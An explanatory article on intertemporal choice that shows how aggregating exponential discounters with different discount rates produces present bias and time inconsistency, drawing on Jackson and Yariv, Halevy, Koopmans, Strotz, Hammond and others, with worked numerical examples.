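# Time inconsistency when selves with different discount rates are aggregated

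## Discounting, unanimity and time consistency

Intertemporal choice is the branch of economics and decision theory that studies choices whose consequences arrive at different times, such as how much to save, or whether to have an operation now or next year. People usually care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting, and some people discount much more steeply than others. Discount rates may also differ within one person. Someone who wants to finish a degree and also wants to go out tonight has motives that give different weight to the future, and a person may discount the future more steeply at twenty than at fifty. Reaching a single decision requires combining these preferences. The combined preference can then reverse when the timing of the rewards changes, even though none of the individual preferences does. Since the 1960s, economists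 have tried to work out when this happens and whether any method of combining preferences avoids it.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) illustrate the problem in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with two people who share all their consumption. For each day of delay, one multiplies a reward's value by 0.5 and the other by 0.8. They decide together by adding their valuations with equal weight. They can have 10 utiles today or 15 tomorrow, where a utile is one unit of utility enjoyed in one period. Ten utiles today are worth 10 to each person, or 20 in all. Fifteen tomorrow are worth 7.5 to the impatient person and 12 to the patient one, or 19.5 in all, so together they take the 10 today. If both rewards are delayed by a day, the 10 utiles are worth 5 and 8, or 13 in all, and the 15 are worth 3.75 and 9.6, or 13.35 in all, so together they prefer to wait for the 15.

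The impatient one prefers the 10 in both cases and the patient one prefers the 15, but the amounts they stand to gain or lose change. When the early reward is due today, the impatient one loses 2.5 by waiting and the patient one gains 2. Postponing both rewards by a day halves the loss to 1.25 but reduces the gain only to 1.6, so the gain now exceeds the loss. The same is true for every longer postponement.

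### Streams, parties and aggregates

A stream is a list of what someone consumes or enjoys in each period, starting with the present: C = (c₀, c₁, c₂, …). Ten utiles today is the stream (10, 0, 0, …) and fifteen tomorrow is (0, 15, 0, …). An exponential discounter values a stream by the formula

U(C) = u(c₀) + δ·u(c₁) + δ²·u(c₂) + δ³·u(c₃) + …

Here u converts one period's consumption into utiles, and δ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the discounter multiplies utility for each period of delay. A higher δ means more patience. A utile three days away counts for 0.125 of a utile now if δ is 0.5, and for 0.512 if δ is 0.8. Exponential discounting is defined by applying the same factor to every further period. Moving a reward from today to tomorrow therefore shrinks its value in the same proportion as moving it from day 100 to day 101, so an exponential discounter choosing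 between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one does not switch when both are delayed by another day. Paul Samuelson set out the model in 1937, and Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, describe it as the most widely used model of choice over time.

The formula adds up the periods separately, so it can't account for a good dinner yesterday reducing the appetite for another one today. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge this limitation but still assume the formula for everyone involved. They want to know whether combining preferences causes time inconsistency by itself, so they rule out inconsistency in the individual preferences.

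A party is any one of the preferences being combined. Jackson and Yariv have in mind households, legislatures and company boards, where the parties are different people, but they apply the same mathematics to a single person. Within a person, a party can be either a motive or a dated self. A motive, such as the wish for health or the wish for comfort, is present at every date. Jackson and Yariv point to emerging evidence from neuroscience that the brain processes several motives in parallel, that these respond differently to the timing of rewards, and that some form of aggregation follows. A dated self is the person at one date, with the preferences held then, so Monday's self and Tuesday's self never exist at the same time. Many economic models of self-control set a present self against future ones. Jackson and Yariv distinguish their setting from these models, since in theirs all the parties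 take part in one joint choice.

The aggregate is the single ranking of streams that someone builds from the parties' rankings. In the example it comes from a weighted sum,

V(C) = w₁·U₁(C) + w₂·U₂(C) + …

where a party's weight w is the number that multiplies its utility before the adding up. Only the proportions between the weights matter. With weights of one half each, 20 against 19.5 becomes 10 against 9.75 and the choice is the same. Other aggregates are possible. One could, for instance, rank streams by the utility they give to whichever party gets least from them.

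Jackson and Yariv impose a weak condition on the aggregate, called unanimity or the Pareto condition, which requires it to prefer one stream to another whenever every party does. In the example, the patient party will forgo 10 utiles today for anything above 12.5 tomorrow, while the impatient party requires more than 20. If tomorrow's reward is below 12.5, both prefer the 10 today, so the aggregate must too. If it is above 20, both prefer to wait, and so must the aggregate. Between 12.5 and 20 the parties disagree, so either ranking satisfies unanimity. The equal-weight sum switches to waiting at about 15.4 utiles when the early reward comes today, and at about 14.6 when it comes tomorrow. With a later reward of 15, the sum therefore favors the 10 when it comes today but favors waiting when the 10 comes tomorrow.

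A weighted sum always satisfies unanimity if no weight is negative and at least one is positive. So does a dictatorship, an aggregate that always follows one party. A rule that looks fair, such as ranking streams by their value to the worst-off party, can also be a dictatorship. Suppose both parties in the example get the same utility from each period, and no period brings negative utility. The party with the factor of 0.5 then never values a stream more highly than the other does, so the rule always ranks streams as that party does.

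### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The pair answers both questions in the example on Monday, so the reversal between its answers does not show whether it would later abandon a plan. Suppose that on Monday the pair plans to pass up 10 utiles on Tuesday for 15 on Wednesday, because its summed valuations are 13.35 for waiting and 13 for taking the 10. If the pair adds up its valuations afresh on Tuesday with equal weights, the sums are 20 for taking the 10 and 19.5 for waiting, so it takes the 10. Building the aggregate anew at each decision with the same starting weights is called re-aggregation. With different weights on Tuesday, the pair might have kept to the plan.

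Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that economists had often treated as one, and defines them for single payments at given dates. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, restate them for whole streams. Let Vₜ(C) be the value that a person or an aggregate gives at date t to a stream C whose first entry arrives at t. Let (a, C) be the stream that starts with a and continues with C one period later. Each property must hold for any two streams C and D and any first entry a.

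Stationarity concerns one date only. At a given date, the ranking of two streams is the same when both move back by a period:

Vₜ(a, C) ≥ Vₜ(a, D) exactly when Vₜ(C) ≥ Vₜ(D).

If someone on Monday prefers 10 utiles on Monday to 15 on Tuesday, stationarity requires that, still on Monday, they also prefer 10 on Tuesday to 15 on Wednesday.

Under time invariance, the ranking of futures, measured from the present, is the same at every date:

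Vₜ(C) ≥ Vₜ(D) exactly when Vₜ₊₁(C) ≥ Vₜ₊₁(D).

Choices depend on how far away the rewards are from the present, not on the calendar date. Someone who on Monday chooses 10 utiles immediately over 15 a day later must therefore, on Tuesday, choose 10 utiles that day over 15 on Wednesday.

Time consistency means that a plan ranked best today is still ranked best when tomorrow comes:

Vₜ(a, C) ≥ Vₜ(a, D) exactly when Vₜ₊₁(C) ≥ Vₜ₊₁(D).

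Time consistency requires that a person's preference between rewards on fixed calendar dates stay the same as time passes. If on Monday someone would rather have 15 utiles on Wednesday than 10 on Tuesday, then on Tuesday they must still prefer to wait for the 15.

Millner and Heal let the valuation depend on the date and on everything the person has consumed so far. Past consumption makes no difference for exponential discounters with fixed tastes, so their valuation can depend on the date alone.

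Any two of the properties imply the third. Each property makes two of these three inequalities equivalent: Vₜ(C) ≥ Vₜ(D), Vₜ(a, C) ≥ Vₜ(a, D) and Vₜ₊₁(C) ≥ Vₜ₊₁(D). Stationarity makes the first and second equivalent, time invariance the first and third, and time consistency the second and third. If any two of the properties hold, all three inequalities are equivalent, so the remaining property holds too.

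A ranking that is not stationary must therefore lack time invariance or time consistency, but it need not lack both. Millner and Heal build on this by showing that an aggregate of discounters with different rates can stay time consistent if its weights change over time in the right way.

*Time consistency and stationarity*, a 2017 blog post by Wolfgang Schwarz, contains an objection to Halevy's version of the result. Suppose someone likes an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and is certain to have a glass in nine days. She may well want wine today but not in ten days. Her preferences are not stationary, but there is nothing wrong with them, and on the tenth day she will still agree with them. Schwarz argues that Halevy assumes the neighbouring days do not matter when he compares "this payment at this date" with "that payment at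 that date", although Halevy states that he imposes no such restriction.

This seems right as a point about interpretation, but it does not undermine the proof for streams, because Millner and Heal allow the ranking to depend on past consumption. In their terms, the wine drinker is time consistent but lacks time invariance, since she ranks futures differently after a day with wine than after a day without. Her case shows that time invariance can fail without any change in underlying tastes. Schwarz would rather define invariance over streams that include the past as well as the future, and under that definition time consistency and invariance no longer imply stationarity. The issue does not arise for the parties in Jackson and Yariv's model, because their utility in one period never depends on consumption in another.

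### Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounters

An exponential discounter with fixed tastes has all three properties. By the formula, U(a, C) = u(a) + δ·U(C), so putting the same first entry a in front of two streams multiplies both utilities by the positive number δ and then adds u(a) to each. This preserves their order, so preferences are stationary. Fixed tastes mean that the person uses the same u and δ at every date, which gives time invariance. Stationarity and time invariance together imply time consistency.

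A quasi-hyperbolic discounter applies one extra penalty to everything that is not immediate:

V(C) = u(c₀) + β·[δ·u(c₁) + δ²·u(c₂) + δ³·u(c₃) + …]

with β between 0 and 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues trace the formula to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968 and credit David Laibson with making it popular in economics in 1997. Take β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. On Monday, 15 utiles on Tuesday are worth 15 × 0.63 = 9.45, so the person takes 10 on the spot. Also on Monday, 10 utiles on Tuesday are worth 6.3 and 15 on Wednesday about 8.5, so the person plans to wait. On Tuesday the comparison is once more 10 against 9.45, and the plan fails. Such a person has present bias, a greater impatience about delays that start now than about equal delays that start later. The formula is the same every day, so time invariance holds. Stationarity fails, as Monday's two answers show, and time consistency has to fail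 with it, since together with time invariance it would have brought stationarity back. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, drew a practical consequence: people who discount in this way have a reason to restrict their own future choices, for example by holding savings in an asset that they cannot sell at a moment's notice.

When people count time from a moving present, only exponential discounting prevents broken plans. Someone who instead attaches a fixed weight to each calendar date, say 1 to Monday, 0.6 to Tuesday and 0.5 to Wednesday, compares Tuesday with Wednesday the same way on Monday as on Tuesday, whatever the weights. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that the shape of the discount function matters less than whether time is measured from the present or from a fixed point. Stationarity can also occur without time consistency.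 A person who discounts exponentially at 0.8 on Monday and at 0.5 on Tuesday is stationary on each day, but can rank the same options differently on Tuesday and abandon Monday's plan.

| Who decides | On Monday: 10 on Monday or 15 on Tuesday | On Monday: 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday | On Tuesday: 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter, factor 0.8 | 15 | 15 | 15 | all three |
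| Quasi-hyperbolic discounter, β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 10 | time invariance |
| Fixed weights for calendar dates: 1, 0.6, 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 15 | time consistency |
| Exponential discounter, factor falls from 0.8 to 0.5 overnight | 15 | 15 | 10 | stationarity |
| Equal-weight sum of factors 0.5 and 0.8, re-aggregated on Tuesday | 10 | 15 | 10 | time invariance |

In its answers to these questions, the pair that re-aggregates cannot be told apart from the quasi-hyperbolic discounter.

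Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia questions of this kind about money. Each student chose between $100 immediately and an amount between $99 and $110 a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and an amount in the same range in five weeks. Four weeks later, the students chose again between $100 immediately and an amount a week later. Halevy recorded the amount at which each student switched to waiting. A student is stationary if the two switching points from the first session match, time invariant if the switching points for immediate money match across sessions, and time consistent if the switching points for weeks four and five match across sessions. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 had all three properties, 25 were only stationary, 15 were only time consistent, 12 were only time invariant, and 24 had none.

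Only 3 of the 117 students showed the textbook pattern of present bias with time invariance. Of the 61 who went back on their earlier choices, 25 had made stationary choices in the first session. An experimenter who ran only that session would have missed these students, and would have wrongly suspected inconsistency in the 15 who were not stationary but kept to their choices. The counts depend somewhat on how a match is defined. If switching points one dollar apart count as a match, the share with all three properties rises from 35 to 48 percent. Money is also an imperfect stand-in for utility, since a student who is short of cash in week four will look impatient that week whatever her tastes. Halevy found signs of this among the 25 students who took every immediate payment on one of the $100 lists, only 4 of whom were time invariant. A repetition with 59 other students and different incentives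 gave similar proportions.

### Koopmans's theorem and a difference of terms

Stationarity implies much more than its wording suggests. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) asked whether the preference for earlier satisfactions, an idea he took from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, follows from simple postulates about how someone ranks consumption over an infinite future. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that economists now cite the paper for a by-product of this work, a characterisation of exponential discounting. The characterisation rests on three main conditions.

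The main conditions are stationarity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that small changes to a stream do not make its place in the ranking jump. Independence means that the ranking of two streams does not depend on periods in which they are identical. For example, whether someone prefers coffee today and tea tomorrow to the reverse must not depend on what they will drink next week. A ranking meets these conditions, along with some technical ones, if and only if the exponential formula reproduces it with a single function u and a single discount factor δ.

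To derive the single discount factor, Bleichrodt and colleagues first assume independence only for the first two periods. Stationarity extends this to the second and third periods, then to the third and fourth, and so on, until trade-offs among any set of periods are independent of the rest. Standard results on additive utility then allow them to write the value of a stream as a sum, f₀(c₀) + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + …, in which each period may still have its own function.

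By stationarity, putting the same first entry in front of every stream does not change their order, so f₁(c₀) + f₂(c₁) + f₃(c₂) + … must rank the streams as the original sum does. Two sums of this form agree on every comparison only if one is a rescaling of the other, apart from added constants. Hence f₁ is some number δ times f₀, f₂ is the same δ times f₁, and so on. Writing u for f₀ gives the exponential formula. δ is below 1 if we also assume that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on preference.

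Koopmans never specified exactly which streams his ranking covers. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that if his postulates apply to every conceivable stream, they imply that utility is bounded. They fix this by ranking only streams whose discounted utility is finite. Jackson and Yariv avoid the problem by keeping each period's consumption between 0 and 1.

The theorem gives a quick test of whether an aggregate is stationary. If parties with discount factors 0.5 and 0.8 share the same u, the equal-weight sum of their discounted utilities is continuous and satisfies independence. But this sum multiplies utility by 0.65 for the first day of delay and by about 0.68 for the second, so it has no single discount factor and cannot be stationary.

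Jackson and Yariv use the term "time consistent" differently from Halevy. They apply it to a utility function that satisfies two conditions. The first, stationarity, requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when the same entry is placed in front of both. The second, independence, requires that the ranking stay the same when both streams are changed in the same way over periods where they coincide. Both conditions concern a single ranking at one moment. Their impossibility theorem shows that when parties have different discount factors, any aggregate that respects unanimity is either a dictatorship or "time inconsistent". The theorem is therefore primarily about stationarity.

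The reason for their usage is that the utility function in their model has no date index, and if people evaluate streams in the same way in every period, preferences are stationary exactly when they are time consistent. Jackson and Yariv say in a footnote that the two concepts are similar under that condition. Millner and Heal reply that this condition, time invariance, is essential to the conclusion and that an aggregate need not satisfy it. They also quote a 1964 paper in which Koopmans and two co-authors had already warned that stationarity implies nothing about the ordering that will apply one period later.

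The difference also affects how to read the evidence. Jackson and Yariv ran a laboratory experiment in which subjects chose streams on behalf of other people, whose discount factors the experimenters had fixed in advance. They report that three quarters of these planners showed present bias and fewer than two percent were time consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that subjects made every choice once and for all, so the experiment provides strong evidence against stationarity but little evidence about whether a planner would abandon a plan. To test that, an experimenter would have to let the planner choose between two streams, give the group the first period of the chosen one, and then ask the planner to choose again between what remained of both.

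## Hammond on changing tastes

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people carry out their own best plans. He considered someone who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a period of time and chooses the division that seems best today. Later she is free to reconsider, and her wants and means are exactly what she expected. Strotz concluded that she will generally depart from the plan anyway, because she now ranks the remaining possibilities differently.

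Suppose a consumer has 100 units to consume over three days, and consuming c units in a day gives her utility ln c. She is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, so on the first day she multiplies the three days' utilities by 1, 0.63 and 0.567. She does best when an extra unit would add the same discounted utility on every day, since otherwise she could gain by moving consumption between days. With logarithmic utility an extra unit adds about 1/c, so she divides the stock in proportion to the multipliers and plans to consume 45.5, 28.7 and 25.8 units. On the second day she has 54.5 units left, and her multipliers for the two remaining days are 1 and 0.63. She consumes 33.4 units instead of 28.7, which leaves 21.1 for the last day.

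Strotz proved that when people discount the future by its distance from the present, only exponential discounters confirm their plans every time they reconsider them. He called this the harmony case.

Strotz described two ways of dealing with the conflict. One is precommitment, which means removing or penalizing the later options that would spoil the plan. He chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months rather than nine, even though this meant giving up interest. He thought people would precommit more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities, because uncertainty also makes them willing to pay to keep options open. The other is consistent planning, in which a person discards every plan she expects to abandon and picks the best of the rest.

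### The potential addict

Hammond (1976), in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice*, extended the problem beyond saving and spending. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains that the tastes of Strotz's consumer change simply because time passes, whereas Hammond also covered people whose own choices change their tastes. Hammond focused on the reversal of a preference, whatever its cause.

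In his example, someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. If she tries it, she must then decide whether to stop while it is still harmless or carry on and become an addict. Beforehand, she ranks trying the drug and then stopping first, abstaining second and addiction last. Once she has tried it, she prefers addiction to stopping. She can no longer abstain by then, so her later opinion of abstaining cannot affect what she does.

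A naive chooser ignores the coming change in her tastes. She tries the drug because she intends to stop, then finds that she prefers to carry on, and ends up with the outcome she originally ranked last. A sophisticated chooser, who follows Strotz's consistent planning, considers the second decision first. She predicts that she would carry on if she tried the drug, so she rules out the plan of trying it and then stopping, even though stopping would be possible. She prefers abstaining to addiction, so she never tries the drug.

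In a later essay, *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond compares the person deciding whether to try a drug with Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. Odysseus found a further option, to listen while unable to steer. This gave him the equivalent of trying the drug and then stopping, without a second decision at which he could go wrong. Hammond regards the naive chooser as plainly irrational. He considers the sophisticated one rational in a sense, but only because she recognizes that she is in a game between two people with different tastes, herself before trying the drug and herself afterwards.

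### A cycle among three outcomes

The sophisticated chooser behaves sensibly at each step, yet her choices are inconsistent with one another. The inconsistency appears when we remove one outcome at a time and keep the order of the decisions the same.

No single ordering of abstaining, stopping and addiction accounts for the choices she makes when one of them is impossible. If she cannot abstain, she has to try the drug, and her only decision comes afterwards, when she chooses addiction over stopping. If she cannot carry on, perhaps because there is only one dose, she decides beforehand and chooses stopping over abstaining. If nobody who tries the drug can stop, she again decides beforehand and chooses abstaining over addiction. An ordering that put addiction above stopping and stopping above abstaining would have to put addiction above abstaining as well.

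The naive chooser makes the same choices as the sophisticated one from each pair, since with only two outcomes a wrong prediction has no effect on where she ends up. They end up with different outcomes only when all three are available, in which case the sophisticated chooser abstains. If carrying on were impossible, she would instead try the drug and stop, although she does not become an addict in either situation. For a person who picks the top outcome of a fixed ordering, losing an outcome that she would not have ended up with makes no difference.

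Choices are coherent if a single ordering accounts for them. The potential addict's choices are incoherent because of what Hammond called an essential inconsistency. In the passage that Lotito quotes, Hammond describes this as a reversal of preference over time such that, if the person had anticipated it, she might have chosen "quite a different option". A reversal is therefore an essential inconsistency only if foreseeing it would have given her a reason to avoid it.

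In the drug example, whether this happens depends on where the person initially ranks abstaining. In each row of the following table, she prefers stopping to addiction before she tries the drug, and reverses that preference afterwards.

| Initial rank of abstaining | Naive chooser ends up | Sophisticated chooser ends up | Choices from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | abstaining | abstaining | abstaining over addiction over stopping |
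| Second | addicted | abstaining | a cycle |
| Third | addicted | addicted | addiction over stopping over abstaining |

A naive person who ranks abstaining last still breaks her plan. But foresight would not have kept her from addiction, because she prefers addiction to abstaining, and her choices fit a single ordering. The reversal produces a cycle only when abstaining ranks between the other two options. Lotito summarizes Hammond's general result in the same terms, saying that naive and sophisticated choice are both incoherent when there is an essential inconsistency, and that they coincide and are coherent when there is none.

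Strotz's consumer with logarithmic utility also breaks her plan without behaving incoherently. She consumes 45.5 units on the first day even if she foresees that she will redivide the remaining stock on the second, because with this utility function the share she sets aside does not depend on how she will later divide it. The naive and the sophisticated consumer therefore both consume 45.5, 33.4 and 21.1 units over the three days. Someone who attached the fixed multipliers 1, 0.73 and 0.46 to the three calendar dates would do the same and would never break a plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) studies such cases, in which one unchanging utility function describes the behavior of a person whose tastes change. The two people would behave differently if they could precommit. On the first day she would lock away 25.8 units for the third, which the person with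 fixed multipliers would refuse to do.

Hammond's use of the word "consistent" can mislead. Lotito notes that naive and sophisticated choice are both consistent by Hammond's definitions, even when they are incoherent. In the later essay, Hammond explains that the naive addict does at the second decision exactly what she would do if it were her only decision. Her behavior conflicts with her plan but contains no contradiction, and he calls this kind of consistency almost a tautology. Time consistency is a stronger requirement, and the potential addict's preferences do not meet it whether or not she foresees the change in her tastes.

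### Changing tastes or temptation

The sophisticated chooser's decision also depends on when she has to make it. If she could decide everything at the start, she would choose to try the drug and then stop. When she has to decide in two steps, she abstains, even though the same three outcomes are available. Hammond observes that most normative models of rational choice rule this out, because they require the choice to depend only on the available outcomes, not on the sequence of decisions leading to them. He calls this requirement consequentialism.

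Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, question whether such behavior involves a change of tastes. They discuss a saver who buys an asset that she cannot sell early, because she knows she would spend the money at once if the asset were liquid. On Strotz's view, her present self is restraining a later self who disagrees. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that she may instead have the same ranking at every date. She most prefers to spend little and have no way of spending more. Her second choice is to have the liquid asset and spend it, and her last is to have the liquid asset and resist spending it, because resisting is so unpleasant.

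The same treatment removes the cycle from Hammond's example. Suppose that at every date the person ranks four possibilities from best to worst: stopping with no more of the drug within reach, abstaining, addiction, and stopping with the drug still within reach. This ordering yields her choice from each pair of outcomes, and it also makes her abstain when all three outcomes are available. The cycle arose because "stopping" covered two situations that she ranks first and last.

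Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that the saver's choices fit both interpretations. Precommitment helps one self at the expense of another if tastes change, but helps the person at every date if there is only temptation. The drawback of the temptation interpretation is that the value of an outcome depends on what else the person could have had. Hammond's cycle shows that no ordering of abstaining, stopping and addiction fits the choices, but an ordering might still fit if the outcomes were described more fully.

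### Whether a plan the later selves will follow exists

Consistent planning assumes that one of the plans a person would carry out is best. Such a plan always exists when there are finitely many options and decisions and no ties. She can find it by working out what she would choose at the last decision, then using that prediction to work out what she would choose at the one before, and so on back to the present.

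Ties become a problem when the options form a continuum. Suppose a person decides today how much money to leave for tomorrow, and wants to leave as much as possible provided that she will save it. She knows that tomorrow she will save any sum below 50, spend any sum above 50, and be indifferent between saving and spending exactly 50. If she would spend the 50, there is no best amount to leave, because for every sum below 50 there is a larger one that is also below 50. She could assume that tomorrow she will settle the tie as she would like today, but in a longer series of decisions, two earlier selves may want a later one to settle the same tie in opposite ways.

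Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari took up this difficulty in a 1973 article. According to Gul and Pesendorfer, Peleg and Yaari treated the person at each date as a separate player and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. They were therefore looking for a plan that no self would want to depart from on its own, rather than a best plan. Gul and Pesendorfer build on an example from the article to show that Strotz's model may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices.

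Gul and Pesendorfer also prove a more specific result about quasi-hyperbolic discounters who can consume any amount between 0 and 1. If, whatever these people have consumed so far, there are always two very similar plans, one they would commit to now and another they would choose later, then the quasi-hyperbolic model cannot represent them over more than three periods. Gul and Pesendorfer do not conclude that the model is useless, because their earlier theory of self-control approximates it so closely that no finite set of observed choices could tell the two apart. These complications do not arise for the potential addict, who has only three outcomes and no ties between them.

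### Resolute choice

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a third way of choosing, resolute choice, besides the naive and the sophisticated. A resolute chooser makes the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even if she would by then prefer something else. In Hammond's example, she tries the drug and then stops. Unlike Odysseus, she has only her decision to hold her back.

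A resolute person gets the outcome she initially ranked first, whereas a sophisticated one gets her second choice. Resolute choice may also be better for her later self. Suppose that after trying the drug she likes addiction best but would still rather stop than have abstained. Then both her earlier and later selves prefer stopping to abstaining, yet sophisticated choice leads her to abstain, which violates unanimity between them. Kodritsch's *A note on the welfare of a sophisticated time-inconsistent decision-maker* shows that in problems with a finite horizon and no indifference, such a violation cannot occur unless there is an essential inconsistency.

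The main objection is that the resolute chooser acts against her own preference at the second decision. Strotz had already stated the underlying principle that a plan's having been best yesterday does not make it rational to follow today if it is no longer best. The shared advantage over abstaining does not answer this objection, because by the time she has to stop, she can no longer abstain, and she prefers addiction to stopping. The advantage explains why she would want, beforehand, to be someone who keeps resolutions, but it gives her no reason to keep this one if her tastes have really changed. A defender can reply that she also cares about keeping her resolutions, but then she prefers stopping, all things considered, when the moment comes, and Hammond's description no longer applies to her.

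Resolution also has to be psychologically possible. That is more plausible for someone who planned to watch one episode of a series and now wants to watch another than for someone with an addiction.

### Aggregates as choosers with changing tastes

The potential addict is one person whose ranking changes, and the example does not depend on combining the preferences of several people. Hammond's later essay does contain an example about unanimity, but he presents it separately, as a less striking kind of inconsistency. In it, two people rank four outcomes. One ranks them b, d, a, c from best to worst, and the other ranks them a, c, b, d. Both prefer a to c and b to d, but they disagree about every other pair.

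Suppose they must first choose between two branches, one offering a or d and the other b or c. They take the first branch, intending to choose a. When they get there, unanimity does not rule out d, because b was the only outcome both preferred to d, and b is no longer available. If they consider only the remaining outcomes, they may end up with d, although both would have preferred b. To avoid this, they have to remember what they gave up. The problem arises even though neither person's ranking has changed, because unanimity leaves most pairs unranked. A weighted sum with fixed values for the four outcomes would avoid it by ranking every pair.

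A weighted sum of discounters that is rebuilt at each date has the potential addict's problem instead. On Monday, the pair with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 prefers 15 utiles on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it prefers the 10. Suppose the pair can also take 6.6 utiles on Monday, but only by giving up both later rewards.

| Option | Impatient party, Monday | Patient party, Monday | Sum on Monday | Sum on Tuesday |
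|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 utiles on Wednesday | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 | 19.5 |
| 6.6 utiles on Monday | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 | no longer available |
| 10 utiles on Tuesday | 5 | 8 | 13 | 20 |

Taking the 6.6 utiles corresponds to abstaining, taking the 10 to addiction, and waiting until Wednesday to stopping. If the pair is naive, it turns down the 6.6 on Monday to wait for the 15, then takes the 10 on Tuesday, which was its last choice on Monday. If it is sophisticated, it takes the 6.6 immediately. Its choices from pairs of options form the same cycle as before. To be resolute, it would have to wait on Tuesday even though its new sum favors the 10, and so no longer act on the re-aggregated preference.

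The essential inconsistency appears only when Monday's reward is between 6.5 and 6.675 utiles. Below that range, the pair ends up with the 10 utiles on Tuesday whether or not it foresees the reversal, and above it, the pair takes Monday's reward in either case. The reversal between Tuesday and Wednesday exists whatever the size of Monday's reward.

Gul and Pesendorfer's appeal to temptation does not apply here, because each party's utility depends only on what it consumes, not on what it could have had. The aggregate's tastes change even though neither party's do.

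## Why a weighted sum of discounters is biased toward the present

The pair with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 reverses its choice because each day of delay shrinks the impatient party's discounted utility faster than the patient party's. More generally, when exponential discounters share a utility function, any weighted sum of their utilities that gives positive weight to at least two with different discount factors becomes more patient as the rewards move further away, whatever the rewards are.

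### The discount factor implied by the sum

With weights of one half each, the pair's sum multiplies a utile that arrives in t days by

D(t) = ½ · 0.5ᵗ + ½ · 0.8ᵗ.

The multiplier is 1 for today, 0.65 for tomorrow, 0.445 for the day after and 0.3185 for the day after that. Dividing each multiplier by the one before it gives the sum's implied discount factor for one more day of waiting. This factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow, which is the average of the two parties' factors, and 0.445/0.65, or about 0.685, between tomorrow and the day after.

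| Days until the wait begins | Impatient party's share of the multiplier | Implied discount factor for one day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.650 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.685 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.716 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.741 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.760 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.797 |

A utile ten days away is worth about 0.001 to the impatient party and 0.107 to the patient one. A delay from day ten to day eleven therefore matters almost only to the patient party, so the weighted sum's discount factor for that extra day is close to the patient party's 0.8.

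In general, the implied factor for the day that begins after t days is an average of the parties' factors,

s₁(t)·δ₁ + s₂(t)·δ₂ + …, where sᵢ(t) = wᵢδᵢᵗ / (w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ + …).

The share sᵢ(t) is the fraction of the multiplier that comes from party i. Each day, the implied factor rises by the variance of the parties' factors, weighted by these shares, divided by the current implied factor. At the start, both of the pair's factors are 0.15 away from their average, so the variance is 0.0225. Dividing by 0.65 gives 0.035, the step from 0.65 to 0.685. The implied factor keeps rising unless everyone with positive weight has the same factor, because only then is the variance zero.

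The starting weights affect how quickly the implied discount factor rises but not its limit. If the impatient party has 99 percent of the weight, the implied factor starts at 0.503. The patient party's share still grows by a factor of 1.6 a day relative to the impatient party's, and is larger by the tenth day.

The patient party gains this influence only over comparisons between distant dates. The sum still multiplies a utile ten days away by only 0.054, half the patient party's own discount factor, so the impatient party still affects any choice that involves an immediate payoff.

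### Present bias

Jackson and Yariv define present bias by two conditions on choices between a single earlier reward and a single later one. First, postponing both rewards equally never switches the aggregate's preference from the later reward to the earlier one. Second, for every gap between the rewards and every length of postponement, there is some pair of rewards for which the aggregate prefers the earlier one when it is immediate but the later one after the postponement. They prove that a weighted sum meets both conditions if the parties share a continuous, strictly increasing utility function and at least two parties with different discount factors have positive weight.

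Because the implied factor rises with delay, postponing both rewards can change the pair's choice between 10 utiles and a larger amount a day later only once, from taking the 10 to waiting. If the larger amount is 15, postponing both by one day is enough to make the pair wait. If it is 13, the pair waits only when the 10 utiles are at least five days away. If it is below 12.5, the pair never waits, because both parties prefer the 10 at any distance. For rewards several days apart, the discount is the product of the implied factors for the days between them, and postponement raises every one of these factors, so the choice shifts in the same direction.

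The bias toward the present can reverse if the two parties don't share a utility function. Suppose the pair is choosing between a short holiday now and a long one a day later, and the impatient and patient parties have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The impatient party gets 4 utiles from the short holiday and 11 from the long one, while the patient party gets 10 and 11. By waiting, the impatient party gains 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 and the patient party loses 10 − 8.8 = 1.2, so the pair waits. If both holidays are postponed by a day, the gain falls to 0.75 and the loss only to 0.96, so the pair prefers the short holiday. Postponement still increases the patient party's influence, but in this case the patient party prefers not to wait.

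The pair answered the questions about 10 and 15 utiles as a quasi-hyperbolic discounter would, but it discounts differently. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 applies a factor of 0.63 to the first day and 0.9 to each later day, so its daily factor changes only once. A weighted sum reproduces this exactly only in the extreme case where one party, with a weight of 0.3, cares only about today and the other, with a weight of 0.7, discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.9 per day. In that case, β is the second party's weight.

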